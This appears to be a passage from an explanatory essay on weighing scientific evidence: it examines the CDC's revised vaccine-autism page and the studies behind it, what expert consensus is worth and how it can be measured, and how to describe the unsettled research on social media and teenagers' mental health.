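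None of these explanations has held up. Taylor and colleagues' pooled odds ratio for thimerosal was 1.00, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.31. Frank DeStefano and colleagues (2013) compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no link between autism and the number of antigens (the substances in vaccines that the immune system responds to) received by age two.

The largest study is on aluminium, which manufacturers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response. Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues (2025) used the records of 1.2 million Danish children to study 50 conditions. The relative risk of autism was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.89 to 0.97) for each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines before the age of two. According to CIDRAP's *No link between aluminum-adjuvanted childhood vaccines, conditions such as autism*, the median child had received 3 milligrams.

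The whole interval is below 1, more likely because children with early problems received fewer vaccines than because aluminium prevents autism. If that lowered the ratio by 10%, the corrected upper limit would be an increase of about 8% per milligram. The median age at the end of follow-up was also only five, and many autistic children are diagnosed later.

Although the Danish study looked at aluminium, it probably also provides a good deal of evidence about the DTaP, polio and Hib vaccines. Danish infants receive all three in one combined injection, so a child who had received less aluminium had often had fewer doses of each. The study provides much less evidence about hepatitis B, rotavirus and flu vaccines, because Denmark does not routinely give them to infants.

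The comparison that CDC wants, between children who received these vaccines and children who did not, is hard to make. CIDRAP reports that 15,237 Danish children, or 1.2%, had received no vaccine containing aluminium. If 1% of them were autistic, that would be about 150 cases, and the margin of error from chance alone would be about 17% either side of the estimate. That would be enough to rule out a large effect if the two groups were otherwise alike. But parents who refuse every vaccine probably differ from other parents in several ways, including how readily they take a child to a doctor, and nobody knows how much bias those differences would add.

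### A correlation and a cohort

The CDC notes that autism has become more common since the 1980s as infants have received more vaccines. It adds that correlation does not prove causation but "does merit further study". It also cites a 2014 study which found that, of many suspected environmental causes, aluminium in vaccines correlated most strongly with the rise in autism.

That study compared trends over time without checking whether the autistic children were the ones who had received more aluminium. Mandell calls this the weakest kind of epidemiological evidence. Almost anything that has increased since the 1980s will correlate with autism diagnoses, and doctors have also broadened what they count as autism and become better at noticing it.

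We can check whether aluminium could explain the rise. CDC's surveys found autism in about 1 in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 and 1 in 31 in 2022, an increase of almost five times. CDC cites an estimate that its 2019 schedule exposed children to 4.925 milligrams of aluminium by 18 months. Suppose that each milligram multiplies the risk by the same amount, and that the earlier children received none. The increase per milligram would have to be:

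(150 / 31)^(1 / 4.925) − 1 ≈ 38%

The earlier children did receive some aluminium, so the true figure would have to be higher. Even 8%, which allows for a sizeable bias in the Danish study, is far too small.

Trends can also count against a link. The Japanese city of Yokohama stopped using MMR in 1993, and Hideo Honda and colleagues (2005) found that autism diagnoses kept rising among children born there afterwards. By its own standard, CDC should mention this trend too.

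Studying a question should require less evidence than answering it, so CDC could reasonably treat a weak correlation as a reason for research while rejecting a cohort study as proof of safety. But researchers have now done that research. CDC counted a comparison of national trends as a reason for further study, so it can't fairly dismiss studies of individual children for being observational too.

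### One result out of more than 540

CDC's use of the Danish aluminium study is the clearest case of a double standard. CDC mentions that the study found no increased risk, but then cites a figure from the supplement. Among children born between 2007 and 2018, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a statistically significant 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis on the autism spectrum. Here CDC does not repeat its concern that Danish data may be unreliable for American children, or its objection to retrospective studies.

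The result is weak evidence because of the number of other results it came from. In a response to critics, the editor of the journal that published the study wrote that its secondary analyses included "over 540 comparisons". If aluminium affected nothing, we would still expect 2.5% of them to show a significant harm:

540 × 0.025 ≈ 13 or 14 false alarms

We would expect about as many false signs of benefit. Many of the comparisons involve the same children or related diagnoses, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters. This doesn't change the expected number, but the actual number could be well above or below 13.

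This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 540 comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 540, or about 0.00009. That threshold is very strict, especially when comparisons overlap, and can hide real effects. It is better to treat the surprising result as a prediction and test it on children who were not in the original data.

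There are other reasons to doubt the figure. An increase of 67% per milligram would make Asperger's syndrome almost five times (1.67³) as common in children who had received 3 milligrams as in those who had received none. It would be strange for such a large effect to appear in one diagnosis, in one range of birth years, while autism as a whole became slightly less common with more aluminium. FactCheck.org reports that the Asperger's result came from a small number of cases, which makes large errors more likely.

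Anyone who believes the Asperger's result because it is statistically significant should also believe the result for autism as a whole, which is significant in the opposite direction and comes from many more cases.

CDC treats a study of the hepatitis B vaccine similarly. The study found that parents reported autism three times as often in children vaccinated in their first month. But it included only about 30 autistic boys, and federal reviewers judged the evidence insufficient in 2014. CDC reports that judgment, but immediately afterward says that no studies support the safety claim.

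### How autism researchers replied

Many researchers replied that the CDC was asking for the impossible. Mandell compared its position to "you haven't proven that ghosts don't exist", and the vaccine expert Paul Offit said that scientists can never prove a negative. Hviid said the CDC had reversed the burden of proof.

Quoting the upper limit from the 2019 MMR cohort would have answered CDC more directly than saying "you can't prove a negative." Mandell's comparison with driving is also a better answer. He said nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism, and by CDC's reasoning pregnant women should stop driving. "Not ruled out" applies to thousands of ordinary exposures that nobody has tested, so it isn't by itself a reason to suspect any one of them.

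In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the psychiatrist Eric Fombonne accused CDC of picking data to fit its authors' beliefs and said that for years no scientist had thought more research was needed. That seems right about MMR, but it is too strong for vaccines on which official reviewers still called the evidence insufficient in 2021. Fombonne said he would not trust any new finding from CDC unless it had specified the analysis in advance and released all the data and code. That standard is demanding but fair for a sensitive question, and researchers on both sides could meet it.

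Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads the Coalition of Autism Scientists, suspected that CDC had changed the page to prepare the public for findings from data mining by David Geier. Kennedy had recruited Geier, who is known for anti-vaccine views. No such finding had appeared by the following summer.

### The page and the research in 2026

CDC never removed the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" from the page. It added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor who had voted to confirm Kennedy. In July 2026 CDC changed the page again, and Cassidy said he would support the nominee to lead the agency. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, notes that CDC still described the heading's claim as not evidence-based. By September the footnote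 said only that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism and that the health department would keep supporting research.

The department had promised a "comprehensive assessment" of those causes. In June, Seitz and Tahir (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records for Clues* that Kennedy wanted to examine the data of millions of Americans through state organisations that share medical records. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that by mid-August the project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link with vaccines. Tager-Flusberg told them it was the most closed project she had ever heard of.

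Walker (2026) reported in June, in *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized*, that three studies Kennedy favours were also being retracted or scrutinised. Kennedy demanded that a journal explain one retraction, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Insists Scientific Journal Explain Retraction Of Anti-Vaxx Article He Liked* (2026). It is reasonable to ask a journal for its reasons. Even justified retractions, though, only remove support for a link and don't show that there is none.

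On 10 August, President Trump ordered a reduction in the vaccines recommended for children without waiting for the assessment. The order does not directly mention autism, but Seitz and Armour report that he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. The fact that nobody has ruled out a link is a poor basis for such a decision, because it does not show how likely a link is, while the diseases that the vaccines prevent are a known danger. Whooping cough, for example, can kill young babies.

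### What an accurate page would say

CDC was right that one sentence could not describe the evidence on every vaccine, but it could have written two.

For MMR, the accurate statement is close to the old one: "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Studies of more than a million children have found no increase in risk, and leave room for a very small one at most." UC Davis Health's *The Measles, Mumps and Rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism* (2026) makes the first claim in its title. An increase of 1% is still possible, but "does not cause" normally allows for that, and a parent who reads "not ruled out" will imagine a much larger increase.

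For the other infant vaccines, the page could read: "There is no good evidence that any of these vaccines causes autism. Large studies of ingredients that several of them contain, or used to contain, have found no increase in risk. Few studies have compared children who received each vaccine with children who did not, so the direct evidence is weaker than for MMR."

The second statement is less comforting, and CDC may once have avoided it for fear of discouraging parents from vaccinating. That accusation appears on the new page. It would have been harder to make if CDC had admitted the gap earlier and given the reasons to think a large effect is unlikely.

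## How can an outsider tell a settled question from an open one?

Few parents can check the Danish vaccination registers, so most have to rely at least partly on agreement among researchers. That agreement is good evidence, but it is hard to measure and sometimes wrong. A reader with an hour can supplement it by asking a few questions about the studies.

### What expert agreement is worth

The Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes has made the best-known case for trusting a scientific consensus. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she compares scientists to plumbers. We trust plumbers with pipes because they have training and a record of success, and scientists have both in studying the world. Scientists also check one another's work through peer review, conferences and appointments, so one person's bias seldom decides the outcome.

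This checking works best when the critics differ from the people they criticise. Technology and Society's *BOOK REVIEW* points out that Oreskes therefore treats trust as a matter of degree, and that a consensus deserves less of it when the researchers are too alike.

One of Oreskes's own examples shows another limit. In Radsken's interview *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she defends dentists who recommend flossing despite a lack of good trials, because they can see that people who floss have healthier gums. But people who floss probably also brush more carefully and smoke less. A thousand dentists who all see the same self-selected patterns don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Oreskes says that even a single-blind trial is impossible, but researchers could ask a random half of volunteers to floss and have an examiner inspect everyone's gums without knowing who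 had been asked.

The Durham philosopher Peter Vickers relies on agreement even more heavily. He thinks the evidence for a major scientific claim is too vast and specialised for any individual to assess, as *Second level evidence for future proof science* explains, so outsiders shouldn't try. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of the book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, argues that a claim will last as long as science does if it meets two conditions:

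- The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse.
- At least 95% of that community would call the claim a scientific fact.

According to Vickers, no claim that met both conditions has ever been overturned. This is hard to verify because nobody surveyed the scientists of 1850 or 1950, so historians have to estimate how many of them agreed. Knowing that a claim later failed can bias them toward concluding that agreement was below 95%, or that the community wasn't diverse enough.

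A perfect record in a small sample is also weak evidence that failures are very rare. If 5% of such claims eventually failed, the chance of finding no failures among 60 of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So 60 successes would rule out failure rates much above 5%, but ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300.

A claim can also fall short of the 95% agreement criterion and still be sound. One that 80% of researchers accept may be well supported, and a decision may not need agreement as high as 95%.

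### Asking the scientists

Vickers has since tried to measure agreement directly. He first asked Durham scientists whether colours exist outside the mind, which mostly produced an argument about semantics, according to Coda Story. For a larger test, described in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) chose the claim that a virus causes Covid-19, which hardly any scientist disputes. They emailed 20,085 scientists in 12 countries and asked whether science had put this "beyond reasonable doubt". About a third replied, and 93.2% of them agreed.

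Even this claim fell short of 95%, and the wording seems to be partly responsible. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the team asked again whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes Covid-19, without mentioning reasonable doubt, over 99% of the 143 people who replied agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest treating about 93% agreement as a solid consensus in this kind of survey. This is sensible, but no single percentage can mark a settled question, because the result depends on how researchers ask.

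The level of agreement a survey finds may also depend on who replies. Halfway through the survey, 95.2% of 4,505 respondents had agreed, which implies that only about 89% of the later 2,302 did. If the scientists who never replied agreed at the same rate as the late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%.

Physicists agreed as often as everyone else. Most were presumably trusting virologists, so thousands of answers may depend on the judgement of far fewer people.

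The philosopher James Ladyman objected in Coda Story that scientists reach agreement through meetings, journals and committee reports, not by giving everyone an equal vote. A good committee report is more informative than a poll because it gives reasons, but a poll can correct a false impression that experts are split. Coda Story describes a Czech study in which people believed that only half of doctors trusted the Covid vaccines. In fact, 90% of the 9,650 doctors surveyed trusted them, and telling people this increased vaccination. IASC, the network that grew out of the pilot, lists 80 institutions that have provisionally agreed to take part in further surveys.

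### Dating the end of a controversy

Another approach is to look at which papers researchers cite. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman reasoned that rival camps mostly cite their own side, and that this division fades once the argument is over.

Shwed and Bearman measured the division with a statistic called modularity. A computer sorts papers into groups that cite one another heavily, then subtracts the share of citations expected to stay within a group by chance from the share that actually do. With two equally large camps, chance alone would keep about 50% of citations within a camp. If 90% stay within one, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If 55% do, it is 0.05. They repeated the calculation for successive periods, adjusting for the growing number of papers, and took a lasting fall in modularity as a sign of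 consensus.

In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) summarise the different routes to agreement they found. Climate research followed a "spiral", in which researchers settle one question quickly and move on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because researchers already agreed and were responding to critics outside the field.

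The method can contradict a claim that researchers are divided. In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said there was "considerable disagreement" among sociologists about how children of same-sex couples fare. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) analysed 19,430 publications and found that the divisions had faded between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s. Low modularity doesn't show what researchers agree on, so adams and Light also read the most-cited papers. By 2000 these overwhelmingly reported no disadvantage for the children.

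The date is approximate. The search also picked up irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins. When Adams and Light kept only papers closely linked to the court's expert briefs, consensus seemed to arrive later.

Critics object that the method treats a citation that praises a paper the same as one that attacks it. Shwed and Bearman reply that telling them apart would require expert judgement, which they wanted to avoid because experts may take sides. That is a fair reason, but two camps that constantly argue with each other might still look united. Modularity could also fall because the losing side retired or stopped getting grants.

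### When the experts were wrong

By the early 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts. In observational studies, women who took it had a third to a half less heart disease. But in the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women reported in 2002, heart disease was 29% more common with oestrogen and progestin than with a placebo (confidence interval 2% to 63%). The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies had probably been healthier and richer to begin with.

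Doctors then overcorrected somewhat. The women in the trial were 63 on average, and later analyses suggested that the risks are lower for those who start treatment soon after menopause. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from many of these products.

Most experts wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s. An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. Drugs that reduced acid had healed ulcers, but most came back after patients stopped taking the drugs, which was a clue that the old explanation was incomplete.

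Stories like these make mavericks look more reliable than they are. Scott Alexander's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) checks a list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed and later vindicated. One is Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. But Bakker learned the idea from a professor at Yale, and within seven years of his first paper Scientific American was describing a "dinosaur renaissance". Oreskes says renegades are sometimes right, but most of the time "they are just renegades". An outsider who always sided with the consensus would have been wrong about ulcers for about a decade, but would probably have been right far more often than someone who backed every maverick.

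Agreement is weakest as evidence when the experts share a reason to be wrong, such as fear for their reputations. Skeptic gives the hypothetical example of a dentist who doubts that chewing gum is good for teeth but keeps quiet at a convention because most colleagues recommend it. Each doubter who keeps quiet makes the agreement look stronger to the next. Experts may also share a national outlook. Vickers and colleagues note that American, British and Australian geologists tended to dismiss continental drift from the 1930s to the 1950s, while South Africans were more open to it, so an international survey might have revealed the disagreement.

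Finally, a whole field may rely on one weak method. Before 2011, psychologists widely accepted findings produced by the same procedures that appeared to demonstrate precognition that year. A survey would have shown how many of them believed those findings, but someone would still have had to examine the studies to learn whether the procedures worked.

### Five questions about the studies

Vickers is right that an outsider can't master all the evidence, but checking a few of its features takes much less expertise:

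1. How narrow is the confidence interval around the pooled estimate, and does it include effects large enough to matter?
2. Does the effect shrink in better and larger studies, and if so, does it settle above zero?
3. Do independent methods agree, particularly methods with different weaknesses?
4. Has the estimate stopped moving as new studies arrive?
5. What result would each side accept as decisive?

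In the early 1990s, the evidence for hormone therapy would have done well on the first question, because the observational studies were large. But it would have failed the third, because nearly all of it came from comparing women who had chosen hormones with women who had not.

### Social media and adolescents' mental health

Whether social media harms teenagers is a harder question to classify, because prominent researchers interpret much the same evidence in opposite ways. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since about 2010, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that the science does not support this and that young people who already have problems may use social media differently.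 Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, argues that the associations are too small and the data too poor to justify alarm.

Surveying experts has not resolved this. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues, including Haidt, asked more than 120 researchers to rate statements on the subject. Between 92% and 97% endorsed the main conclusions, but these were worded cautiously. One was that social media use among girls "may be associated" with body dissatisfaction. Odgers could agree with that and still not accept that social media is the cause.

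**The interval.** Researchers know the average correlation between social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression fairly precisely. Luisa Fassi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 143 studies of over a million adolescents. Among those with mental health conditions, time on social media had a correlation of 0.08 with these symptoms, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.15. Results for other adolescents were similar. In a 2022 meta-analysis covering all ages, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 with depression. If the correlation is 0.12 among teenagers and both measures follow bell curves, about 54% of teenagers who use social media more than the typical amount have worse than typical symptoms, compared with 46% of lighter users.

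Orben and Przybylski (2019) found an even weaker link. In data on over 350,000 adolescents, use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which is a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objects that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. He puts the correlation for girls and social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.2. Even that is modest, and could be part of the "crud factor", the weak correlations found between almost all human traits and behaviors.

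**Better and larger studies.** Experiments can show whether social media is the cause, and they mostly find small effects. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average d of 0.09 (interval −0.02 to 0.20). Johannes Thrul and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that giving up social media for less than a week made people feel worse, while a week or more improved their mental health by about 0.17. People may need time to get over missing it, which would favour Haidt's reading. But Thrul's team chose the one-week cutoff after the results were known, and another 2025 meta-analysis by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues found that abstaining had no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

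The largest experiments are more informative. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts. In results published in 2025, people who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than those who left for one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. Over 35,000 people took part, so chance probably doesn't explain the result, at least for Facebook. However, participants knew they had left Facebook, and hoping to feel better could account for a difference this small.

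Smaller studies often report much larger effects. A Danish trial in 89 families found that cutting children's leisure screen time for two weeks improved their behaviour and emotional health by about half a standard deviation. But the parents who rated the children knew which ones had cut down. The trial also restricted all kinds of screens, so it provides little evidence about social media in particular.

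Some evidence may also be missing. In November 2025, court filings alleged that Meta, which owns Facebook, had abandoned a study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, which an outsider can't judge without seeing the study.

**Do independent methods agree?** Different methods agree that average effects are small, but not on whether social media causes them. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. That counts against Odgers's suggestion that troubled children simply use social media more. But in January 2026, University of Manchester researchers reported that heavier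 use did not predict later symptoms among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14.

Another study published that month, of about 100,000 Australian pupils, found that moderate users of social media generally had the best well-being. Heavy users did worse, and so did some older pupils who used none. Teenagers with few friends may have less reason to use social media, so this pattern need not mean that moderate use improves well-being.

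A natural experiment gives Haidt more support. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The students didn't choose when Facebook arrived, which removes much of the selection bias. But they were older than the teenagers in the present debate, and Facebook was very different then.

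**Movement.** The average correlation has been fairly stable, at about 0.1 in several reviews since 2020, but the experimental estimates still depend on which trials reviewers include. Unlike streptokinase, social media also keeps changing, so an exact estimate of Facebook's effect in 2005 might be of little use for judging the effect on a 13-year-old watching short videos in 2026.

**A decisive result.** Haidt argues that experiments on individuals underestimate the harm of social media, because a teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. If the whole group left, they might all benefit. This is plausible, and a trial could test it. Orben is helping to lead one in Bradford, planned for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, in which whole year groups will cut down together. Results are expected in 2027.

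If the pupils did cut down and the interval excluded any worthwhile benefit, Haidt's argument about groups would be much weaker. A clear improvement of 0.2 would be hard for Przybylski or Odgers to dismiss. An estimate near 0.05 might satisfy nobody, because the interval could easily extend 0.1 either side, as in many large school trials, leaving room for both no effect and a useful one. The two sides should say now how they would interpret each result, as the experts on precognition did.

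### What is answered and what is open

Some parts of the question have answers. Heavier users have slightly worse mental health on average. For adults, taking a few weeks away from Facebook or Instagram does not greatly improve mental health on average.

It is less clear how much social media contributed to the rise in depression. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. If symptoms follow a bell curve, making every girl's symptoms 0.1 standard deviations worse would raise the share from 12% to about 14%, and making them 0.2 worse would raise it to between 16% and 17%. Effects of the size researchers have measured would therefore explain less than half of the rise. But even the smaller effect would not be trivial, because it would mean roughly 250,000 more girls with depression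 in the United States.

Two other parts of the question are open: how much young teenagers would benefit if all their friends cut down too, and whether any harm is spread evenly or falls mainly on a few teenagers. Evenly spread harm and concentrated harm call for different policies, and most studies are poor at telling them apart.

### What to say instead

Each state of evidence needs its own sentence:

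| State of the evidence | Instead of "the jury is still out" |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone has looked | "There are too few studies to tell, so we have to rely on other knowledge." |
| The studies are too small | "The trials could easily have missed a useful effect." |
| The studies share a possible flaw | "Many studies find a link, but the same bias could explain them all." |
| The interval is narrow and close to zero | "Large effects are excluded; small ones are not." |
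| The interval excludes every effect that matters | "Any effect is too small to matter for this decision." |
| The effect varies | "It works in some settings, and we don't know about others." |
| The effect is clear but its value is disputed | "We know roughly what it does. People disagree about whether it is worth the cost." |
| The answer is clear but someone disputes it | "The evidence answers this question, although some people reject the answer." |

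The sentences are more useful when they include numbers, such as how large an effect the studies rule out. A broad question may need several sentences. For social media, an accurate summary would be: "Teenagers who use social media heavily are slightly more depressed on average, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to social media. Adults who give up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks feel very slightly better. We don't yet know what would happen if whole groups of young teenagers cut down together."
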